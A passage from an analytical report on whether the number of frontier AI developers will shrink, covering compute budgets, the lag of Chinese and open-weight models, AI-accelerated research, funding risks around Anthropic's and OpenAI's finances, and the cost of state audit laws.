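4. All five budgets in the table grow at the same rate, and nobody else enters.
5. Anyone who can pay for chips can get them.

The price of staying at the frontier in 2028 is then

$$7 \times 3.5^3 \approx 300$$

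or $300 billion a year. If half of that goes on training and experiments, the training programme alone costs $150 billion.

| Yearly growth of budgets | Largest budget in 2028 | Developers that can pay $300 billion | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $280 billion | 0 | – |
| 3-fold | $490 billion | 2 | Google, OpenAI |
| 3.5-fold | $770 billion | 4 | Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic |
| 4-fold | $1,150 billion | 5 | all five |

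The number able to keep up goes from none to all five within a range of growth rates too narrow for anyone to forecast. The top row can't happen, because the frontier is whatever the best-funded developer builds. If nobody could pay $300 billion, the cost of training would grow more slowly than it has so far. The bottom row is also unrealistic, because it has the five spending about $3.6 trillion between them in 2028, while the whole industry's capital spending would reach only about $2.9 trillion if it kept growing by 70% a year.

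That leaves two to four developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing faster. It reportedly spent $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, and a full year at the second-quarter rate would be roughly 3.5 times what it spent in 2025. If Anthropic kept spending at that rate while the others tripled their budgets, three developers could pay. These figures don't show whether investors will keep covering bills of this size.

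The first assumption, that a developer can't stay at the frontier while spending much less than the leaders, is the most doubtful. Several Chinese developers have come close to staying there on much less.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers that far behind can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models, which is loosely called distillation.

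Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers have an advantage in inventing new methods. Having few chips forces a developer to be economical, and DeepSeek has produced some well-known efficiency improvements. But testing new methods also takes a lot of computing, and the richest developers can pay for the best researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

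Developers can copy the leaders' advances, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Leaders can also learn from the papers their followers publish.

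Distillation helps followers more than leaders. In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so the model being trained can't be too small. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that such training contributed little, if anything, to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in July 2026.

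Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves a follower several times the computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The lag between leaders and followers gives a rough check on that guess. If the leaders' effective computing grows by a factor of $G$ each year, a developer with $r$ times less falls behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln G}$$

If computing grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year, $G$ is 15, and a tenfold gap should put a follower about ten months behind. A lag of only four months would correspond to a gap of about 2.5-fold, so followers would be making up a factor of four by copying and distilling, which fits Epoch AI's guess.

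### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models released since January 2026 lag closed models by four months on its Capabilities Index. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most closed ones are American, so this lag is also a fair guide to how far the smaller Chinese developers are behind. Other measurements give longer lags.

| Who measured it | What it covers | Lag behind the leaders |
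|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
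| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general capability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks and matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. Earlier open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's tests. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for such work when it came out, but found it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

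The followers seem to be staying about the same distance behind the leaders. The lag in general capability grew by a month and AISI's cyber lag shrank, but both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's score.

A follower that lags by four months may need longer than that to catch up. The average gap behind Epoch AI's estimate was 8 points, which would take followers about seven months to gain at the usual 14 points a year. The lag is shorter because it is measured from the first closed model with the same score, and the leaders have made a lot of progress since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

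Public benchmarks may also make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference could arise because testers use outside companies to run Chinese models on private questions, and a badly configured copy scores worse than the original.

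In May, Dario Amodei gave an estimate closer to the longer figures, putting China 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Axios also reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only ten weeks later. Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on several important benchmarks, but most of these tested other skills, so its release doesn't show that he was wrong about cyber capabilities.

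A developer half a year behind the leaders can still find customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Income from such work could pay for more chips, but American export controls may stop Chinese developers from buying them. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

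### How often the lead changes hands

The leaders have found it much harder to stay ahead of each other. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks.

Some of these changes happened when a developer replaced its own model. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, the lead passed from one developer to another six times in eight months, all among three companies. It went from OpenAI to xAI in July 2025, back to OpenAI in August, to Google in November, to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI in March.

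Several of the margins are too small to show which developer was ahead. Grok 4 overtook OpenAI's o3 by less than a fifth of a point, and each model's confidence interval was about ten points wide. It is safer to say that the top developers were level for most of the period. They were still close in September, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164.

Anthropic is the best example of a leader that caught up despite using less computing. It spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on computing in both 2024 and 2025. The followers in China face a gap several times as large, so Anthropic's success is better evidence that three to five well-funded developers can keep up than that dozens can.

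### Whether AI-assisted research widens the gap

The lead would become harder to close if the leaders' own models sped up their research, which is how the argument for a compounding lead begins. Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of this effect in the autumn of 2026. Nearly all the data come from the companies, which had reasons to impress investors as well as to warn the public.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's research work Claude does and how much people do. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the index reached 26% for work that Claude leads. It had been below 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", and Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).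 Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which would affect the rates even if the agents had not improved.

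The agents are much better at some jobs than others. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reported that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

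OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Taken at face value, the computing answer means that losing the agents would be like having 1.4 times less computing. For a follower with a tenfold disadvantage in chips, having no agents would raise the effective disadvantage to about fourteenfold and add less than two months to its lag in the formula above. The staff were guessing, and only about a short period, but even a large error would leave chips as the bigger part of the gap.

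The same report shows that activity can grow a lot without a matching change in results. Each researcher's agents worked 11 times as many hours in October as in May. But OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the industry. The two rates cover different periods, so the real difference could be smaller or larger.

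The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff between August and October. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, as 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and little to faster growth in computing.

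METR is independent, but the figure tracks scores on an index that Anthropic built, according to Thomas in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying that details of what caused the speed-up would help others go faster.

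Epoch AI's scores for public models are a rough outside check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 10.5 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November. It then rose by about 18 points a year until Fable 5.1 in September 2026. That is 1.7 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. But OpenAI's score rose by only about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had been behind for most of 2025, so some of its acceleration may have been catching up.

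If AI does double the pace of research, smaller developers can get some of the benefit by using agents themselves, but agents are expensive. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. That is more than $500,000 over a working year, several times what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher. OpenAI can run the agents at cost on its own machines. A smaller developer would have to pay the list price or use a weaker model, so this advantage also depends largely on computing power.

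A permanent lead would require the speed-up to feed itself. Suppose each new generation of models makes research $s$ times as fast, but the next equally large improvement takes $d$ times as much research to find. Each generation then takes

$$\frac{d}{s}$$

times as long as the one before. With $s = 1.5$ and $d = 1.2$, every generation takes 20% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If the two numbers are the other way round, every generation takes 25% longer.

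METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't settle which case applies, because it shows only that progress sped up once, while agents were spreading through the company, and can't separate $s$ from $d$. In July, METR (2026) explained why better measurements are scarce. Most benchmarks of AI research either have no human results for comparison or use textbook problems, which are a poor guide to work at the frontier, and it is very difficult to run an experiment that compares researchers with and without AI.

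### Models that the leaders keep to themselves

Everyone outside the companies measures the lead with released models, but the leaders also have unreleased ones. Suppose a leader finishes a model $k_L$ months before the public sees it, and a follower holds its own back for $k_F$ months. The true lag is

$$\text{measured lag} + k_L - k_F$$

The lag measured from public releases matches the true lag if both developers wait equally long before releasing their models. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of seven.

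There is good evidence that $k_L$ is above zero. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models. In November, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text, the skill that pretraining teaches, including figures for an internal model that was clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Before late 2025, OpenAI made most of its progress by teaching models to reason after pretraining, which other developers copied within months. Better pretraining may be harder to copy if it comes from scale. But OpenAI has admitted that it tested the models on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden improvement is an artefact of the measurement.

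Withholding a model also stops followers from distilling it, which is the method that has helped them most. A leader could use its best system for its own research and sell only a weaker one, but it would give up revenue while its computing bill is tripling every year. A close rival with an equally good model could also win its customers by releasing first, so leaders in close competition are less likely to withhold models for long than a single leader that is well ahead.

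## Whether a funding downturn would reduce the number of developers

A developer can triple its computing power every year only while someone pays for it. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the newer start-ups have relied on investors. If investors lost confidence, a developer could drop out even if its models were as good as anyone's.

### From nervous investors to a missing developer

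Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, expects a downturn to start in the bond market, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). He thinks that AI is useful but that the boom depends on borrowed money, on government deficits that inflate company profits, and on technology companies investing in AI developers that then buy their services. If lenders demanded higher long-term interest rates, he argues, AI companies could no longer pay for their expansion.

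A price war could cause the same shortage by cutting revenue. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reported that developers were offering discounts of up to 75% on access to their models, and described this as a bet that the competition will be temporary and the survivors will dominate. Developers can keep offering such discounts only while someone covers their losses.

If funding falls, a developer can't cut its costs as quickly, because it reserved its computing years ahead. Anthropic's filing disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece on a progressive news site. Anthropic must pay $498 billion of this even if it never uses the computing. That is more than seven years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. Spread over ten years, the payments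 would be about $50 billion a year, which current revenue would cover. Over five years, they would be about $100 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue would have to keep growing to cover them.

Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes a scenario in which competition slows Anthropic's growth just enough that its computing commitments force it to sell itself to a company like Amazon or Apple. The buyer would need income from other businesses. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that these companies can afford short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the long run.

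The effect of a funding downturn on the number of frontier developers depends on who buys a developer and which parts of it they take. If Amazon bought Anthropic and kept it training frontier models, the number would stay the same, because Amazon's own models aren't at the frontier. If Google bought Anthropic and merged the two research programmes, there would be one fewer. There would also be one fewer if several buyers hired Anthropic's staff and took over its computing contracts, leaving a company that no longer trained models.

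### Money and losses in late 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman noted that hyperscaler shares were 27% below their peak and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. Then Jensen Huang abruptly left Nvidia, which he had led since its founding. The Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in one week, erasing its gains for the year, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026), and a large fund of chip shares was 42% below its summer peak.

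The fall began before Huang's departure, which probably made it worse. The Nasdaq 100 had dropped 6.4% on 5 November, and investors were worried about debt, poor returns and possible regulation. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November and AI shares rallied.

Anthropic went public during this period, on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation in history. The total later rose to $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale bought extra shares. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to seven companies.

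Reports of Anthropic's value differ because they count different shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only the shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion including shares that staff and investors could still acquire, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The often-quoted $1.5 trillion also includes those additional shares, but uses the offer price of $83. On 24 November the shares fell below that price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* put the company's value then at about 40 times its sales over the previous year.

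Anthropic is close to covering its costs. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In the third quarter it had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. The loss was about $13.5 billion including pay in shares.

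OpenAI has also found it harder to raise money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. That $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses at the third-quarter rate, although accounting losses can differ from cash spent. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, so it isn't about to run out of money.

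OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026 and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027. The delay isn't clear evidence of a downturn, because Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* in June, well before the market fell, that Altman was considering waiting for a higher valuation. But by December, OpenAI was trying to raise money in a worse market than the one in which it had chosen not to list.

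### How a $10 billion quarter became $70 billion a year

OpenAI's revenue figures seem to contradict each other. Axios reported in late September that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. But revenue for the quarter then ending was $10 billion, a rate of $40 billion a year.

Annualised revenue takes the pace at the end of a period and projects it over twelve months, so a fast-growing company's figure will be higher than four times its latest quarter. OpenAI has said that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% during the third quarter. If it grew smoothly by 70% to reach $R$ at the end of September, revenue for the quarter would be

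$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{R - R/1.7}{\ln 1.7} \approx 0.194R$$

With $R$ at $50 billion, this gives $9.7 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. With $R$ at $70 billion, it gives $13.6 billion, far too much. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* also reports that OpenAI told its investors it had ended September at roughly $50 billion. The Paypers reports that the company projected $70 billion for the end of 2026. The September report may therefore have repeated the projection or used a broader measure of revenue.

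Even the $50 billion figure may overstate OpenAI's revenue. The company's second-quarter margin implies revenue of about $6.7 billion. That was 18% more than in the first quarter, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, so first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion. OpenAI forecasts $35 billion for the whole year, which, after the first three quarters, leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth. That is an annual rate of about $50 billion, the same as at the end of September, so either the forecast is cautious or some of the annualised revenue does not become actual revenue.

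### Which developers are most exposed

| Developer | Who pays | Likely effect of a funding downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta | Mainly advertising | Can continue, but shareholders may demand cuts |
| Tencent, Alibaba, Xiaomi | The company's other businesses | Can continue on a smaller scale than the American leaders |
| xAI | SpaceX, listed in June 2026 | Can continue, or stop and rent out its chips |
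| Anthropic | Customers, plus almost $120 billion from its flotation and private sale | Has a large reserve, but needs growth to pay for its contracts |
| OpenAI | Customers cover just under half its costs, investors the rest | Has to slow its spending |
| Moonshot, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection | Mostly investors | Run short first |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Depends on the fund's profits |
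| Abu Dhabi's Falcon team, the Swiss public consortium | Governments | Can continue, but far from the frontier |

The start-ups would probably fail first. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing, so the $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it had no other expenses. Their failure would not change the number of frontier developers, because none of them has reached the frontier.

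OpenAI is the most exposed of the five leaders to a funding downturn. It expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If its computing bill tripled again, from $50 billion to $150 billion, that revenue would fall $45 billion short. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, the shortfall would be $80 billion, four times the funding round OpenAI is struggling to complete. But if OpenAI kept its computing bill at $50 billion, it could pay the whole bill even with the lower revenue, provided its contracts allowed this.

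OpenAI would therefore be more likely to stop growing than to collapse, and whether it stayed at the frontier would depend on its rivals. Suppose methods keep getting three times as efficient each year and Google doubles its computing while OpenAI's stays flat. OpenAI would fall three to five months behind in the first year and six to nine months behind by the end of the second, according to the formula that converts a gap in computing into a lag. The best Chinese developers are about six to nine months behind now. If Google froze its spending as well, OpenAI would not fall behind. A downturn that hits only the independent developers is much more likely to cause consolidation than one that hits everyone.

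Google and Meta are not fully protected. Common Dreams reports that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative for a second consecutive quarter. Some of the cloud companies' profits also come from their stakes in other developers. Sumit Sharma (2026) points out in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings for the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. None of this was cash. If developers' valuations collapsed, the cloud companies would lose these gains and some of their largest customers while deciding whether to rescue any developers.

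Today's prices also limit who could buy the leading developers. Hardly any company could pay $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, even in shares. After a 90% fall it would cost $125 billion, half of xAI's valuation in its takeover by SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia would be the obvious buyers because they already own shares in one or both of the independent leaders, though competition regulators could block some of them. If prices fell by less than 90%, it would be easier to hire a leader's staff, or accept its shares in place of unpaid computing bills, than to buy the whole company.

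No frontier developer gets most of its money from a government, but governments can still keep private developers in business by investing in them. MGX, which is backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, is expected to join OpenAI's current funding round. In a downturn, a state that regarded its national developer as essential could invest in it at a lower price.

China's main index of AI and chip shares has already crashed, falling 40% in less than four months. But Baker (2026) notes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that Chinese models were gaining users worldwide at the same time. Investors can lose a lot of money on an industry while its companies keep operating and even grow.

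### What followed the railroad busts

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) quoted his earlier warning that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing.

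The first great railroad crash came in 1873, after Jay Cooke's bank failed to sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific line. Dowd recounts in *Investment Bubbles Are A Feature Of Capitalism, Not A Bug* that more than 100 railroads went bankrupt in the following years. The tracks stayed, and the reorganised network supported decades of growth. Further crashes followed in the early 1880s and the 1890s, according to an interview published by the journalist Derek Thompson.

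Railroad consolidation took three busts and more than thirty years. Companies soon started building again after the first bust, and by 1890 the United States had about three times as much track as in 1870. The crash of 1893 then bankrupted companies that owned about a quarter of the network. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track. This history supports Wheeler's warning about who gains from busts, but it is weak evidence of how many AI developers would disappear after one bust before 2030.

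Another difference between AI and the railroads is that the railroads depended on outside money, while big technology companies have paid for much of the AI boom out of profits. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed wrote in Fortune (2026) that investors had taken comfort from this until recently. The difference is shrinking as AI companies borrow more. Persuasion puts new AI debt at $570 billion in 2026 alone.

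A bankrupt AI developer would also leave behind different assets than a bankrupt railroad did. Smith stresses in *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today* that railroad tracks stayed useful for decades. A consultant quoted in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* called AI chips "perishables" because they last only two or three years. Since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, a three-year-old chip should be worth no more than 30% of its original price, even if it works perfectly. The best models lose their lead within weeks. A railroad's buyer got a route that was hard to duplicate, but the buyer of a failed AI developer would mainly want its researchers, customers and access to electricity, and could hire the researchers without buying the company.

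In one respect, consolidation looks more likely in AI than it was after earlier infrastructure booms. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that hyperscalers, unlike past infrastructure owners, may be able to take a share of what developers earn from using their infrastructure. After the 2001 telecoms crash, cheap fibre helped new internet companies that the cable owners had little power over. A new AI developer, by contrast, would probably rent infrastructure from a cloud company that also sells AI.

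### Who the shake-out forecasts are about

Most forecasts of a shake-out are about companies that don't develop frontier models. Consultants at AlixPartners, which is known for advising companies in financial trouble, told Fierce Network that many application start-ups would have to find a buyer or change course within 12 to 24 months. They also expect distress among neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, because neoclouds pay more than hyperscalers for capital, land and energy. Consolidation among the largest platforms may be several years away. Many of the start-ups use models they don't own, so hundreds could disappear without reducing the number of frontier developers.

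Ruchir Sharma expects a shake-out among about 70,000 AI start-ups to leave a few survivors, but this would not necessarily reduce the number of model developers. Nearly all of these start-ups must be building on other companies' models, since the OECD could find only 47 developers of language models.

The neoclouds matter more to frontier developers than the application start-ups, because some of these developers rent computing from them. Common Dreams cites a report that CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, pays 16% interest on its long-term debt. In a downturn, computing would cost CoreWeave's customers more if it passed such costs on, but less if it went bankrupt and its creditors sold its chips cheaply.

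Newer labs with famous founders come closer to the frontier. In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* doubted that they could compete without billions, or even trillions, of dollars in infrastructure, and suggested that larger companies might buy the promising ones. The founders have since raised billions, but Safe Superintelligence's total of about $8 billion is roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Axios also reported that some analysts suspected OpenAI could face a cash squeeze, because it might need to borrow while Google, Meta and Microsoft had large cash flows. A year later, that looks like a better prediction than the one about the newer labs.

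Other sceptics make claims about value more than survival. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has argued for years that OpenAI is overvalued. Even if he is right, the number of developers might not change, because a company that loses half its market value can keep training models. Chris Wood of the brokerage Jefferies predicts "massive capital destruction" in the United States, with customers moving to cheaper open Chinese models. This would threaten the leading American developers more directly because they would lose revenue as well as investors. It could also leave several Chinese developers closer to the frontier than they are now.

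### How a bust could leave as many developers or more

Anthropic's flotation weakens the argument that only companies with rich parents can survive. It raised nearly $120 billion, about 17 times Anthropic's 2025 computing bill, and most of the money went to the company. As a listed company, Anthropic can also sell more shares. Raising $50 billion would mean giving new investors about 3% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or about 6% if the valuation halved. A halving is quite possible: Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest flotations by Truist, a bank, in which shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. Existing shareholders would dislike a sale at that price, but Anthropic could still pay for its computing.

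Some of this capital depends on AI spending. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them make chips or sell computing, so they gain when Anthropic spends more and would have less to invest in a bust. Amodei has said that he hopes to borrow once Anthropic has an investment-grade credit rating, but lenders would be least willing to lend during a downturn, when he would most need the money. OpenAI is not yet listed and has no credit rating from the main agencies.

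A bust could also make computing cheaper for newcomers. The Indian Express article *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet* describes a "good bust" in which existing AI infrastructure later supports a healthier industry, as surplus fibre did for the internet. Dowd expects the same pattern of collapse, distressed sales and renewed growth. In the Cournot model, with a market size $K$ of 400, halving the fixed cost $F$ from 16 to 8 raises the number of firms the market can support from four to six.

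But established developers could buy the cheap chips too. If they used them to train larger models, the cost of competing would rise again. The newcomers would also need money when investors had stopped providing it. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be the useful assets left over from an AI bust, but these would mostly help developers behind the frontier.

Amazon and Microsoft are better placed than any start-up to use cheap chips and newly available researchers, because they have other income, run their own data centres and already train models. If a bust forced out one of today's leaders, one of its main backers could therefore take its place, leaving the number of frontier developers unchanged.

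## Whether regulation and government action would reduce the number of developers

Governments can reduce the number of developers by making compliance expensive, letting rivals acquire them, or cutting off their access to chips and customers. They can also keep developers in business by blocking mergers and shutting out foreign competition. Of the measures in force or under discussion in December 2026, export controls have the clearest effect on who can compete at the frontier. Audits cost too little to make much difference. There is much less evidence for the bigger claims that safety rules will leave only three labs in the market or that governments will take control of the labs.

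### What an audit costs a developer

The usual argument that regulation causes consolidation is that compliance costs are largely fixed. A company needs much the same lawyers, security staff and paperwork whether it has one million customers or a hundred million, so a small company pays far more per customer. Some of the best evidence comes from data protection. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their suppliers by 15%, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%.

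That regulation applies to almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas American laws on frontier AI apply to very few companies. The strictest so far is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it goes further than the laws in California and New York because developers must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but many of its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

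*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of what audits cost at four levels of assurance. A first-level audit, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, costs $300,000–600,000. A second-level audit, in which they see more confidential material and examine the whole company, costs $1 million or more. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third and fourth levels, which would cost several million dollars a year. Several of the researchers work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some reason to present audits as affordable. Still, the estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor for the cost to matter to a frontier developer.

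| What the developer spends or earns | Amount | A $1 million audit as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the Illinois threshold | $500 million | 0.2% |
| One training programme in 2026 | $300 million | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 | $7 billion | 0.014% |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.0015% |

The $300 million figure is illustrative. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) relies partly on a consultancy's estimates to put the cost of 2026 training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and it projects $1–3 billion per model by late 2027. An audit will therefore be an even smaller share of the training cost by the time Illinois requires one.

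Compliance also takes staff. Fifty people at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue for a developer just over the threshold and 0.03% for Anthropic. That could hurt a small company, but the staff and audit together would cost $21 million, only 0.3% of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025.

In the Cournot model with a market size $K$ of 400, the market supports exactly four firms when the fixed cost $F$ is between about 11 and 16. Raising $F$ by 0.3% would reduce the number to three only if $F$ were already within 0.3% of 16, which has about a 1% chance if every value in the range is equally likely.

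### Who falls under the thresholds

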